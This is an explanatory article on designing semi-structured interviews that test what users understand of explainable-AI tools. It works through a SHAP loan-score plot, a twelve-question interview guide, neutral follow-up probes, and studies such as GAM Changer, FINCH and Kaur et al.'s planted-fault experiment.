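# Semi-structured interviews for finding out what users understand of explanation tools

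## What interviews about explanation tools try to find out

An explanation tool is software that shows a person why a machine-learning model gave an output, or how the model works inside. Many writers call it an interpretability tool, and the research field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Some of these tools draw a chart for a single decision, while others let a researcher examine a language model's internal states. People often need them for practical reasons. Two of the data scientists studied in *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) had to remove odd patterns from their models because lenders in the United States must give reasons to applicants they turn down. One described applicants who phone in and want the model's decision explained immediately.

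A tool that draws a correct chart may still leave its users confused or sure of something false, so researchers interview them. The question "did you understand it?" covers several different things, and what researchers learn depends on which of these they ask about.

### A loan decision, plotted

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides one output of a model among its features, the pieces of information about the case that went into it. Suppose a bank's model gives every loan applicant an approval score between 0 and 1, and the average score is 0.40. One applicant scores 0.60. The SHAP plot for this applicant starts from the average and shows three bars: income adds 0.25, debts subtract 0.10, and years in the job add 0.05.

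0.40 + 0.25 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.60

The bars always add up to the whole gap between the average and the applicant's own score, which here is 0.20.

The method comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players who earn something together might divide it. The features are the players and the gap of 0.20 is what they divide. Suppose the software reveals the applicant's features to the model one at a time, fills in the missing ones from other applicants' records, and notes how far each new feature moves the average score. The movement can depend on the order. So the calculation goes through all six orders in which three features can appear, and a feature's SHAP value is its average movement. (With many features there are far too many orders, and the software usually estimates the average or takes a shortcut.)

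Income might raise the score by 0.20 when it comes before debts and by 0.30 when it comes after them. Each happens in three of the six orders, so the plot shows the average, 0.25. In the same model, debts would lower the score by 0.15 when they come before income and by 0.05 when they come after it, so the plot shows an average reduction of 0.10. A second model in which income adds 0.25 and debts subtract 0.10 in every order would produce an identical plot for this applicant.

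Researchers had used SHAP values to measure feature importance for some time, but according to *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), widespread use began only with the unified framework that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. The framework covers local explanations, such as the loan plot, which concern one case, and global ones, which concern the whole model.

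A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so a plot can show one feature's contribution across its whole range. The horizontal axis shows the feature's values, such as an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The height of the line shows the contribution at each value, where zero is the average contribution.

### Four things an answer can be about

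What a user takes away from such a plot is part of their mental model, the picture of how a system works that they use to explain and predict what it does. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, add that people build this picture through interaction, and that prior knowledge and expectations shape it. A wrong picture can cause harm. In their example, a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company.

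There is less agreement on how much a mental model includes. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to measuring whether explanations work, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues defined it as basically the user's understanding of the AI system. In their revised guide, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they widened the definition to include the user's task, goals and current situation. An interviewer at the bank who followed the 2018 definition would ask a loan officer how the score comes about, and one who followed the 2023 definition would also want to know whether the officer can tell when to overrule it. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI and called the use of the term conceptually fragmented.

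If an interviewer asks the loan officer what she made of the plot, she might answer that income has the longest bar and pushes the score up. This answer shows that she understands the display, and the interviewer can check it against the plot alone.

She might go on to say that without the income figure this applicant would have scored 0.35, since 0.60 minus 0.25 is 0.35. She has read the bars correctly, but they are the same for both models, so you can't tell from the plot whether her claim about the model is true. In the model where the order makes no difference, she is right, because the average score with income unknown is 0.35. In the model where income and debts interact, that average is 0.30.

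*XALIGN* (2026) describes a visual analytics tool of the same name that pairs a panel of feature attributions (numbers similar in kind to SHAP values) with rules extracted from the model. Participants in the study found the attribution panel fairly easy to interpret, but all of them said it was harder to work out why the model had made a particular prediction. The study links this difficulty to interactions between features. The participants were reporting their own impressions, which show where they felt lost but not how much they understood.

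Users can read a plot correctly and still misunderstand the pattern it shows. Wang and colleagues describe a GAM that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma, which anybody can read off the plot. The researchers suspect that the asthmatic patients in the training data did better because they received care earlier. A doctor could conclude from the plot that asthma protects people, and a hospital that used the model's predictions for admissions could turn away patients who need care.

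The loan officer might also say that the plot was clear and had about the right amount of detail. This is satisfaction, which Hoffman and colleagues define as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. Satisfaction questionnaires can still look much like comprehension tests. One item on the paper's scale reads "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". Participants rate their agreement on five levels, and a user who badly misunderstands SHAP can sincerely choose the highest.

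It is easy to mistake users' sense that they understand an explanation for actual understanding. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which describes a tool that adds generated text to SHAP plots, complains that there is no standard metric for how well end users comprehend explanations. Its evaluation relied on a survey of perceived understandability, in which users strongly preferred the plot with text. This is good evidence of what users prefer, but it doesn't show whether the text left them with fewer false beliefs about the model.

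Finally, the officer might say that she would go along with the score, which expresses trust. Better understanding does not always increase trust. If she notices from the plot that the large bar for income comes from a typing error in the application, she understands this output better but should trust it less. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore treats justified mistrust as part of appropriate trust and includes a separate scale for trust.

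Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI Systems*, treat mental models, satisfaction and trust as separate measures, but they name interviews as a method for all three. So a reader who learns only that a team "interviewed users" knows very little about what the team measured, and has to look at the questions.

### What makes an interview semi-structured

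In a structured interview, every participant gets the same questions in the same order. An unstructured interview is close to a free conversation, and participants can raise whatever seems important to them. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares a question guide but may reorder or skip questions and follow up on answers. Johs, Agosto and Weber (2020), in *Qualitative Investigation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recommend structured interviews for evaluating a system when researchers need to compare many users' responses directly. They consider semi-structured interviews useful for researchers who do not yet know the field or its users well and want in-depth answers while keeping some limits on the conversation.

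If a loan officer using an explanation tool says "income was worth a quarter", she may mean 0.25 points on the score or a quarter of the decision, and only one of these is right. In a structured interview without a prepared follow-up, the interviewer records the sentence and moves on. A semi-structured interview lets the interviewer ask what she means by a quarter, but the next participant may never get that question, which makes a comparison between the two less reliable.

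*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) is an example of the structured form. Participants first watched a video on how to set up three explanation methods, including SHAP, and interpret the results. They then completed assigned tasks, filled in questionnaires on satisfaction, trust and usability, and finally answered open questions about their experience with the explanation module. The sequence was the same throughout. The study mostly collected opinions, and because the video had taught participants how to read the plots, even a correct reading would partly reflect that lesson.

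A deeper reason for caution about format is that an interview alone cannot establish whether a user's understanding is correct. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* describes interviews as a way to learn about a person's experiences, opinions and motivations, as opposed to facts or behaviours. Satisfaction and trust fit that description, but understanding fits it only partly. The loan officer can report what she believes about the model, but whether that belief is true is a fact about the model. The researcher therefore needs something to compare her answer with, such as a written list of true statements about the plot (six are enough for the loan example).

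Published studies often leave out basic facts about their interviews. Johs and colleagues tabulated human studies in explainable AI that had some qualitative part. Six entries used interviews, and three of those did not state the interview format.

### The interview at the end of the GAM Changer study

GAM Changer lets people edit a GAM by hand, for instance by selecting part of one feature's curve and flattening it. To evaluate it, Wang and colleagues recruited 7 data scientists through the online issue board of a GAM software library. All seven had built GAMs for their work, four of them in finance. Each session lasted about an hour and began with an 8-minute tutorial. Participants then explored a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, thinking aloud and working from a list of suggested edits. The session ended with a usability survey and a semi-structured interview.

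In that interview the researchers asked about the experience of using the tool, whether it could fit into the participant's workflow, and whether it would help to improve models in practice. These questions are useful for learning whether data scientists will adopt the software, but they do not test understanding. In the survey, participants gave the tool an average of 5.86 out of 7 for being easy to understand and 7.00 for being enjoyable. Both ratings are self-reports, so a participant who misread every curve could have given the same ones.

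The editing tasks gave richer material on what participants understood. In the loan model, the score for repaying rises as the debt-to-income ratio goes from 0% to 3%, stays level, and then falls between 8% and 40%. Five participants said the initial rise made sense because people with almost no debt are likely to have little experience with loans. One of them attributed small bumps in the curve to overfitting, which happens when a model picks up accidental patterns in its training data. Two of the five still raised the scores at the low end, one because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt.

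The participants could evidently read the curve. But their explanation for its rise is a conjecture about borrowers, which a GAM plot can neither confirm nor refute, and the researchers did not set out to grade it. They used the remarks to show how differently practitioners think about editing a model, and the remarks support that well. The remarks would be weak evidence that data scientists understand GAMs, partly because everyone in the sample already worked with GAMs.

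### Interviews among the other methods

An interview is one of many ways to draw out a mental model. Sanchez and colleagues group these methods by what the researcher and participant do. The researcher leads in interviews and open-text questions. The participant leads in think-alouds, where they say what they are thinking while they do a task, and in teach-back, where they explain the tool as if teaching someone else. Other methods use structured judgments, such as prediction tests, or produce an object, such as a drawing or a set of sorted cards. Each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

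Hoffman and colleagues published the most detailed comparison in 2018 and kept it nearly unchanged in the revision. The table below lists the methods that matter most for explanation tools, with an example task for the loan plot added to each.

| Method | Possible task with the loan plot | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Review the application and say every thought | Rich information about the mental model | Transcripts take long to produce and analyse |
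| Retrospection, including teach-back | Explain afterwards how you read the plot | Rich information or a quick look, depending on the form; explaining also helps people learn | People can overestimate how well they understand |
| Card sorting | Group cards such as "income", "average score" and "debts" | Information about concepts and their relations | Sparse data, consisting of similarity ratings |
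| Prediction task | Predict the score of another applicant and say why | Quick look at the mental model | Needs a clear rationale for the choice of cases |
| Diagram | Draw how the model gets from application to score | Rich and thorough picture | Can take time to create |
| Question-answering or structured interview | Answer questions about the 0.40 and the three bars | Researcher can probe selected parts of the mental model | Depends heavily on the researcher's skill at designing questions and interviewing |

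The methods in these rows overlap. Hoffman and colleagues describe a structured interview as essentially retrospection with questions, and retrospection can take the form of an interview. An interviewer can also ask for a teach-back, a drawing or a prediction partway through. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a long literature review, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) considered prediction tasks followed by interviews promising for finding out what users understand. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one method, since a person may do well on one and badly on another.

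The strength listed for interviews in the table is considerable, because an interviewer can ask about things a user doesn't bring up. A loan officer who is thinking aloud might never mention the 0.40 from which the bars start, and her silence would not show whether she knows what it is. People also don't have to be natural explainers. Hoffman and colleagues concede that people may be unable to say everything they understand, or to say it well, but hold that they can express a good deal of it with enough support from a guided reflection on the task.

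The interviewer provides that support, so the method's weakness is its dependence on the interviewer's skill. The row covers structured interviews, where much of the skill goes into writing the questions beforehand. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher also has to decide within a second or two, in front of the participant, whether "income was worth a quarter" needs a follow-up and how to phrase one without giving the answer away. The dependence on skill is probably at least as great there. Two interviewers using the same guide with the same loan officer could collect different evidence. One might record an ambiguous sentence and the other a clear misconception.

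## Writing the question guide and asking follow-up questions

Before interviewing any loan officers, a research team can write down what a correct understanding of the plot would include, build the questions from that list and agree on the follow-ups. The list has to come first. Otherwise the team may discover during the analysis that it never decided what would count as a right answer to "what does the income bar show?"

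### The reference account

This list of true statements is the reference account. For the loan plot, it has six entries:

1. The baseline, the 0.40 from which the bars start, is the model's average output.
2. Each bar is one feature's contribution to this one prediction.
3. The baseline plus all the bars equals the output.
4. The bars describe the model. They do not show what causes people to repay loans.
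5. Features that are correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together, can share credit or shift it from one to the other.
6. A bar does not show what would happen to the score if the applicant changed that feature.

Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, a short proposal for studying mental models that reports no data, name three ways a user's mental model can differ from the real system. It can lack something relevant, contain something irrelevant, or connect the right things wrongly. A loan officer who doesn't know what the 0.40 is lacks a relevant element. If she believes the model also uses the applicant's age, she has added an irrelevant one. If she thinks the bars are steps the model carried out in order, she has connected the elements wrongly. Schrills and Franke point out that a count of correct predictions doesn't show which of these errors a user made.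 They suggest testing people on a mock AI whose rules the researchers wrote themselves, because it may be impossible to extract the rules of a real model. The loan plot is an easier case, since statements 1 to 3 follow from the definition of SHAP values, whatever the model.

Users can misread even statement 1. The value 0.40 is the mean of the model's scores for all the applicants in the comparison data, but SHAP software often labels it "base value" or prints a mathematical symbol there, so users have to guess what it means. They might take it for the pass mark, or for the score of an applicant with average income, debts and years in the job. That applicant's score can differ from the mean score if the model has interactions.

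The words "this one prediction" in statement 2 are easy to miss. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a doctor sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient. She may assume that the value is about the same for similar patients of about that age, but the paper shows a case where the values of close neighbours are unstable.

Some published papers misread statement 4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal claims from applied papers, including that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts whether a patient has diabetes, partly from a reading that both diabetes and a carbohydrate-rich breakfast raise. The breakfast gets a negative value because it offers another explanation for a high reading. Someone who reads this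 value as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect people from diabetes.

For statement 5, suppose the bank also gives the model last year's income tax, which rises and falls with income. One model might rely on income alone, and its plot would show a bar of 0.25 for income and none for tax. Another, about equally accurate, might use both, and its plot would show a bar of about 0.125 for each. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025), a paper on a tool that draws how several features interact, warns that such variations in a SHAP plot can mislead users.

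Statement 6 is probably the one that matters most to an applicant. The bar for debts, −0.10, compares her with the other applicants in the data, whose average may be far from "no debts", so paying off her debts would not necessarily raise her score by 0.10. The bar also doesn't show whether more debt or less would raise her score. In the loan model that Wang and colleagues used, people with almost no debts scored lower than people with slightly more. An applicant with hardly any debts could get a negative bar from a model like that and would raise her score by borrowing.

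Additive models, such as GAMs, are a partial exception. *We Need Explanation Cards* notes that SHAP values exactly recover the change in these models' predictions. If paying off her debts would move this applicant's bar for debts from −0.10 to +0.08, her score would rise by 0.18. She would still need the second value, which isn't on her plot, so statement 6 holds for a single plot. An officer who adds "unless I could see her new bar and the model were additive" knows more than the account requires, and the team should not mark her down for it.

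Half of the account deliberately covers things that nobody can read from the plot, because users fill such gaps themselves. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants often correctly read the ranking and effect of features from a display of local feature importance, the same type of display as the loan plot. But four of them took a feature's current contribution as evidence of which way someone should change that feature. An interviewer who asked only about the ranking would have recorded these four as understanding the display.

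Someone other than the author should check the account, even if the author is an expert. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviewed business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, a related method. It found that in 75.4% of them, researchers inferred a direction of influence from the attributions, for instance by claiming that positive SHAP values mean a variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. It calls such claims controversial. A researcher who learned SHAP from papers like these could easily write an account in which statement 4 is missing or wrong.

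### What different kinds of questions reveal

The most obvious question for statement 1, "Is 0.40 the average score?", gives the statement away, and an officer who has no idea can just say yes. If the interviewer points at the number and asks "What does this stand for?", the officer can still answer "the pass mark" or "the average applicant". A useful rule is that a question may contain only words that are visible on the screen or that the participant has already used. For the loan plot, this rules out "baseline", "contribution" and "cause".

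Questions such as "what does this axis show?" or "what does this bar show?" cover one element of the display at a time. The answers are short and easy to compare across participants. They show whether somebody can decode the picture but little else, because a person might explain every element correctly and still not understand how they fit together.

In a teach-back, the officer explains the plot to an imaginary new colleague. The interviewer learns which elements she considers worth mentioning, in what order, and how she links them. But she may leave out the 0.40 either because she doesn't understand it or because she thinks the colleague would find it obvious, so the guide also needs specific questions later.

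*Measures for explainable AI* suggests asking a broad question like this right after a task: "Can you describe the major components or steps in the [software system, algorithm]?" The question works for software that runs in steps. For the loan plot, an interviewer should drop the word "steps", because it would suggest the misreading that the model deals with income first and debts second.

Asking participants for a prediction makes them use what they believe about the tool. The interviewer might show the officer another applicant's plot with the final score covered and ask her what the score is. The plot starts at the same 0.40 and has bars of +0.10, −0.15 and −0.05. The right answer is 0.30, but she could reach it by a lucky guess. In their guide, Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend asking for a confidence rating and reasons with every prediction. A confident wrong answer points to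 a misconception, while a hesitant one may only be a guess.

The same guide describes studies in which participants watched a replay of a strategy game between two software agents. The researchers paused the replay after every few decisions and asked participants what an agent would do next. After watching a little more, participants described what the agent had done and explained why. Some questions were counterfactual, such as why the agent had not made a different decision.

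For the loan plot, counterfactual questions are the best test of statement 6, because the correct response is that the plot doesn't contain the answer. People also find it hard to recognize what other displays leave out. In *Explanation Navigator*, participants saw the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. Seven of them assumed that the features in that change were the most important ones in the original prediction, which the display didn't show. An interviewer who asks only what participants would do next will miss such inferences, so the guide should always include a question about how they reached their answer.

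Finally, the interviewer can ask when the tool might mislead somebody. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. All of them had postgraduate degrees and long experience, and loan officers may feel this need less. But an officer who can name a situation in which the plot would mislead her has shown understanding that reading questions don't test. The corresponding question in *Measures for explainable AI* is about circumstances in which the software "might lead to error conditions, wrong answers, or bad decisions". With an explanation tool, the interviewer should ask about the plot as well as the model, since a plot can mislead people even when the model works well.

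Opinion questions need a separate block, which can follow the questions about understanding. Participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study that asked experts about explanations under European data protection law, described a local SHAP plot as "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". The last remark clearly alerts designers to a problem, but it doesn't show which of the six statements the person had trouble with.

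### The XAI question bank

Researchers who need ideas for questions often use the XAI question bank in *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020). It lists questions that users might ask about an AI system, in nine categories: the data the model learned from, its output, its performance, how it works overall, why it made a prediction, why it didn't make another one, what it would do if something changed, how to get a different prediction, and what could change without affecting the prediction.

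Liao and colleagues started from existing explanation methods and worked out which user questions each could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM and collected 170 user questions, 124 of which fitted their nine categories. They set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product and condensed the rest into five new forms of question, such as how the system changes over time.

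The questions in the question bank come from users who want to know something about a system, whereas an interviewer wants to know something about the users. The interviewer can still use these questions by having a character in a story ask one and letting the participant answer by continuing the story. The most useful part of the paper for this purpose is a table that matches explanation methods with questions. It matches local feature importance only with "why". "What if" and "how to be that" (the paper's name for getting a different prediction) call for other methods. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), people ask "how to be that" when they seek recourse, and the explanation should then focus on minimal or actionable changes. In the story, an applicant could ask this question by phoning her bank to find out how to get a better score. The reply that the participant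 gives the bank officer will show whether the participant notices that the officer has the wrong kind of explanation for that question.

Copying the bank's wording into a guide would be a mistake. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tested the bank on recordings of 12 art historians thinking aloud while they searched museum collections with an image retrieval tool. Three researchers matched the remarks with the bank's questions and needed a lot of discussion to tell the questions apart. "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" often fitted the same remark. They also found that terms such as "overall logic" and "top rules" were unclear without an explanation. The researchers had written definitions, so a loan officer who hears the question once will have more trouble than they did.

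The study also turned up 11 questions that the bank lacked. Two of them were about the interface, namely what the system allows its users to do and what a particular element on the screen does. Liao and colleagues had interviewed designers about their users, while Sipos and colleagues watched people use the software, which may be one reason the bank lacked such basic questions. These omissions are a reason for an interview guide to include a few questions about plain parts of the display, even if the questions seem too simple to the people who built the display.

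### A guide for the loan plot

The guide below has 12 questions. The participant sees the plot throughout, and the interviewer begins by saying, "I'd like to know how you read this plot. I won't comment on your answers until the end, when we'll go through everything. Some things can't be read from the plot, and 'I can't tell' is a good answer." Without the last sentence, participants may assume that every question can be answered from the plot and start guessing. That sentence is a small hint for the questions about statement 6, but every participant hears it.

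| No. | Question | Type | Statements | Answer that fits the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does this plot tell you? | Open | All | Anything that is true |
| 2 | A new colleague has never seen a plot like this. How would you explain it to her? | Teach-back | All | As many of the statements as she brings up |
| 3 | (Point at 0.40.) What does this number stand for? | Display | 1 | The average of the model's scores |
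| 4 | (Point at the bar for debts.) What does this bar show? | Display | 2 | Debts lowered this applicant's score by 0.10 compared with the average |
| 5 | (Show a second applicant's plot with the score covered.) What score is under here? How sure are you, from 1 to 5? How did you get there? | Prediction with reasons | 2, 3 | 0.30, by adding the bars to 0.40 |
| 6 | When might a plot like this mislead somebody who uses it? | Limits | 4, 5, 6 | Any of these limits, or another real one |
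| 7 | A third applicant has the same income as the first. What can you say about the income bar in his plot? | Prediction with reasons | 2 | It may be different, because it can depend on the rest of his application |
| 8 | The first applicant phones and asks how she could get a higher score. What do you tell her? | "How to be that" | 4, 6 | Which features raised or lowered this score, and that the plot doesn't show what to change |
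| 9 | She pays off all her debts and applies again. Everything else is the same. What can you say about her new score? | Counterfactual | 6 | The plot doesn't show it |
| 10 | One colleague says, "Income added 0.25 to her score." Another says, "A good income makes people pay back their loans." What do you make of each, going by the plot? | Judging claims | 2, 4 | The plot supports the first claim and not the second |
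| 11 | The bank also gives the model last year's income tax and trains it again. What can you say about the income bar in her new plot? | Counterfactual | 5 | It may change, since income and tax can share the credit |
| 12 | Thinking back over your answers, what would you now put differently, if anything? | Review | All | Any real correction |

The questions go from open to specific because an officer can learn something about the plot from every specific question. If she had not noticed that the score can be worked out from the bars, she may notice it when she hears question 5, but her answers to questions 1 and 2 still show what she thought before. Question 6 has to come before questions 7 to 11 because each of those almost gives her an example of how the plot can mislead. Question 12 is for finding out what she has learned from being questioned, so the team should keep those answers separate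 from the earlier ones.

Liao and colleagues used a similar order with their designers. They asked the designers to list users' questions from memory and only then showed them cards with the question bank's categories. If the cards had come first, the designers might well have stuck to the topics on them, and the researchers would have found fewer of the 46 questions that didn't fit. Nobody ran the interviews in the reverse order to check, but the reasoning is sound and the open questions take only a few minutes.

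Question 10 includes a correct claim and a false one because participants given only the false one could guess that something was wrong with it. Question 9 uses "what can you say about her new score?" because "how much would her score go up?" would reveal that it goes up.

### Piloting and revising

A pilot is a trial run with a few people who resemble the later participants. The team listens for answers that would make sense if it had asked a different question. In the evaluation of FINCH, one questionnaire item asked whether the tool helps to validate the displayed results, and it was the only item on the tool's functions with negative responses. Kleinau and colleagues were asking about the features that help users judge how far to trust the display. When they discussed the item with participants, they found that some had taken it as a question about validating the model. The word "uncertainty"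 caused a similar problem. Without the discussion, the ratings would have looked like criticism of the tool. A pilot could have caught the problem before it affected the results.

Liao and colleagues also changed their materials after a pilot. To save time, they reduced nine cards to six by putting "why" and "why not" on one card and the three counterfactual categories on another. They added a blank card for anything missing.

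Two extra trials of the loan guide are worth running before the interviews. In the first, somebody who knows SHAP well answers all the questions. If her answer to question 7 doesn't match the account, either the question is unclear or the account is wrong. In the second, somebody who cannot see the plot answers the same questions. Almost anyone would guess that paying off debts helps with a loan, so this guess is no evidence that a person misread the bar. A fixed follow-up to question 9, "What on the plot tells you that?", separates people who cite the bar from people who cite common knowledge.

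After the pilot, the team should keep the wording of the main questions fixed. If it has to change a question later, it should record which participant was the first to get the new version, because answers to the two versions are not strictly comparable.

### Follow-ups that give nothing away

A probe is a follow-up question that asks for more without suggesting an answer. The suggestions below come from thinking through what each wording gives away and are not experimental results. Four probes cover most situations in the loan interview:

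- "Can you say more about that?" when an answer is too short.
- "What do you mean by 'a quarter'?" when a word could mean several things. The interviewer repeats the participant's own word and doesn't offer a better one.
- "What on the plot tells you that?" when it is unclear whether the answer comes from the plot.
- "How did you get there?" after every prediction.

The team can print these follow-up questions under the main questions where they are most likely to be useful. The interviewer may still have to improvise, and the transcript should include the interviewer's exact words, since whoever analyses the answer needs to know what prompted it.

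Sometimes the best probe is to wait. If the officer says "so the income is... the main thing" and stops, she may still be thinking, and an interviewer who immediately asks the next question loses the rest of the answer. Counting silently to five is usually enough. A much longer pause can feel like disapproval and make her take back an answer she believes.

Leading questions often slip out when the interviewer wants to be helpful or to show that she has been listening.

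| Leading follow-up | What it gives away | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| So the bars add up to the score? | Statement 3 | Where does the 0.60 come from? |
| Do you mean 0.25 points or a quarter of the decision? | The right answer is one of only two options | What do you mean by "a quarter"? |
| Did the red help you see what lowered her score? | Red marks a reduction, and it ought to help | What do the colours show? |
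| But wouldn't that depend on her other features? | Her answer was wrong, and why | What makes you say that? |
| So you wouldn't use this to advise her? | Statement 6 | What would you use this plot for? |

If the interviewer asks "What makes you say that?" only after wrong answers, participants soon work out that it means "try again", even though the wording is neutral. The simplest way to prevent this is to follow up on right answers as often as wrong ones, and to decide beforehand which questions always get a follow-up.

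Contradictions are more difficult. The officer might say in answer to question 4 that the bar compares this applicant with the average, then say in answer to question 9 that paying off the debts would add exactly 0.10. *Measures for explainable AI* describes what psychologists call knowledge shields, which are arguments learners use to protect a simplified and misleading picture from evidence against it. The interviewer can find out whether the officer has such an argument by reading both answers back to her and asking how they fit together. Because this alerts her to the conflict, the interviewer should wait until after question 11 to ask, and group any correction she then makes with the answers to question 12.

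Sooner or later a participant will ask, "Is that right?" The interviewer can refer to the announcement at the beginning: "I'll come back to that at the end. How sure are you at the moment?" The participant's question shows that they have doubts, so the interviewer can follow up with "What makes you unsure?" A nod or an "exactly!" would confirm the answer as clearly as a yes, and a participant who gets one will notice if their next answer doesn't.

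### Help, and what it does to the data

The FINCH evaluation shows what happens when help and evidence get mixed up. FINCH starts with a curve that shows how a model's prediction depends on one feature. The user adds more features one by one, and each time the tool draws a new curve using only cases similar to the current case. With bike rental data, for example, a user might start with the hour of the day, then narrow the data to weekends, and then to weekends in winter.

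Kleinau and colleagues evaluated the tool with five machine-learning experts, all of whom already knew SHAP plots well. The evaluation was a think-aloud study with questionnaires rather than an interview, but it shares some of an interview's problems. The researchers first guided participants through tasks on the bike data and explained how the tool works along the way. Participants then worked on their own with data on diabetes risk and answered questions that tested whether they could use the tool independently.

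All five participants quickly understood the curve for one feature. Some took longer to understand what happens when more features are added, "but with some help all understood it", and the paper counts its requirement of understandable feature interactions as met. It doesn't report what the help consisted of, how many people got it or how often. A researcher may have merely repeated an instruction, or she may have explained what the new curve showed, in which case the participants' correct reading is evidence that they understood her explanation. Readers can't tell which happened, so they can't tell whether the participants could have understood the display without an explanation.

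The hardest view separated a feature's own effect from its interactions with the others. All five struggled with it, and three "eventually felt they understood it", but that describes how they felt after an unknown amount of help. Kleinau and colleagues sensibly conclude that this view may need significant reworking or a longer tutorial. Informal help does little harm when the goal is to improve a tool, since the designers can still see where people get stuck. It becomes a problem when researchers use "all understood it" as evidence that the display works for people who will use it alone.

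An interviewer has to give some help. If the officer has the colours the wrong way round and believes that debts raised the score, her answers to most of the later questions will reflect that error, and the team will learn little about statements 4 to 6. The interviewer can help in small steps, first repeating the question, then using a second wording that the team prepared, then pointing to the relevant part of the plot, and only as a last resort telling the participant something from the reference account.

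The interviewer or a second person should log each of these steps with the time, the participant's request, the exact words of the reply and the statements it affects. An entry might read: "Question 5, minute 14. Asked whether the red bar counts as a minus. I said yes. Statements 2 and 3." From then on, the participant's answers about these two statements count as aided, and the team reports them separately. The team could then write that three of eight officers worked out the covered score unaided and another four did so after somebody told them what red means. This is more useful than "with some help all understood it", and designers can also see from it that the colours need labels.

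Except in such emergencies, the interviewer should wait until after the last question to make corrections. She should still make them, because a loan officer may be reading a real SHAP plot the next morning, and it would be irresponsible to send her back to work convinced that paying off debts adds exactly 0.10. The interviewer could adapt ShadowBox Lite, a procedure described by Hoffman and colleagues in which people read an explanation, note what is good and bad about it, and then compare their notes with an expert's. Here, the interviewer could give the officer the six statements and ask her to compare them with her own answers. If the team plans to interview the officer again weeks later, it has to remember that she has now read the reference account.

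## Interviewing people around a task with planted faults

A loan officer could answer all 12 questions in the guide correctly and still miss a fault in the bank's model in her ordinary work. To find out whether she would notice one, researchers can give her a task and build the interview around it. She then talks about something she has just done, which is easier than describing how she uses such plots in general. If the researchers plant the fault themselves, they also know what she should have found.

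Suppose the field for years in the job is empty on many old applications. The researchers fill the gaps with 6, the average, but only for customers who repaid their loans. A model trained on these data will associate exactly six years with repayment. The researchers then show the officer the plots of two applicants who differ only in this feature. The bar for years in the job is +0.20 for the applicant with six years and +0.04 for the one with seven. If the officer says that six years seems to be ideal, she has read both bars correctly but missed the fault. If she asks why a seventh year should count against anybody, she has noticed the fault, even if she can't guess the cause. She couldn't have noticed it from only one of the plots, so the researchers have to check that the fault is visible in the material they show participants.

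The task alone shows how many faults people found, and the interview can show why someone missed one. An officer who never compared the two bars may need a better display, but a better display might not help an officer who compared them and made up a reason for the difference.

### Six problems in a model of income

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could find common problems using two explanation software packages, SHAP and InterpretML. InterpretML fits and plots GAMs. The results describe these packages and their users as they were in 2020.

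To choose realistic problems, the researchers first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong when they build and evaluate models. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. The researchers sorted the answers into six themes and worked each theme into a public dataset from the 1994 US census. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

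| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age with 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000, so that predictions peak at 38 | 4 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether a model built on 1994 data would work well on current data, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate values | Entered the same type of employer as "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 |
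| Redundant features | Included two features that both represent education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into arbitrary ranges, such as 30 to 60 | 3 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, going by plots for 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

Eleven people took part in the observed sessions, six using the GAM package and five using SHAP. They first answered some questions about their background and usual way of working, then got a printed tutorial and explored the data, the model and the plots on their own. Next they answered ten questions in writing, six of them about the problems in the table. With each answer they rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they understood the plots. Each session ended with a short interview about the tool.

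According to the paper, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems on average, though the counts in the table add up to 29, which would make the average 2.6. Their mean confidence in their understanding was 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues scored generously, giving credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing in the answer to the relevant question, so even a vague doubt could count. Their questions also directed participants to the right plot, for instance by asking about the relationship between age and income, which nobody would do for them at work. The generous scoring and the leading questions make the low counts more striking.

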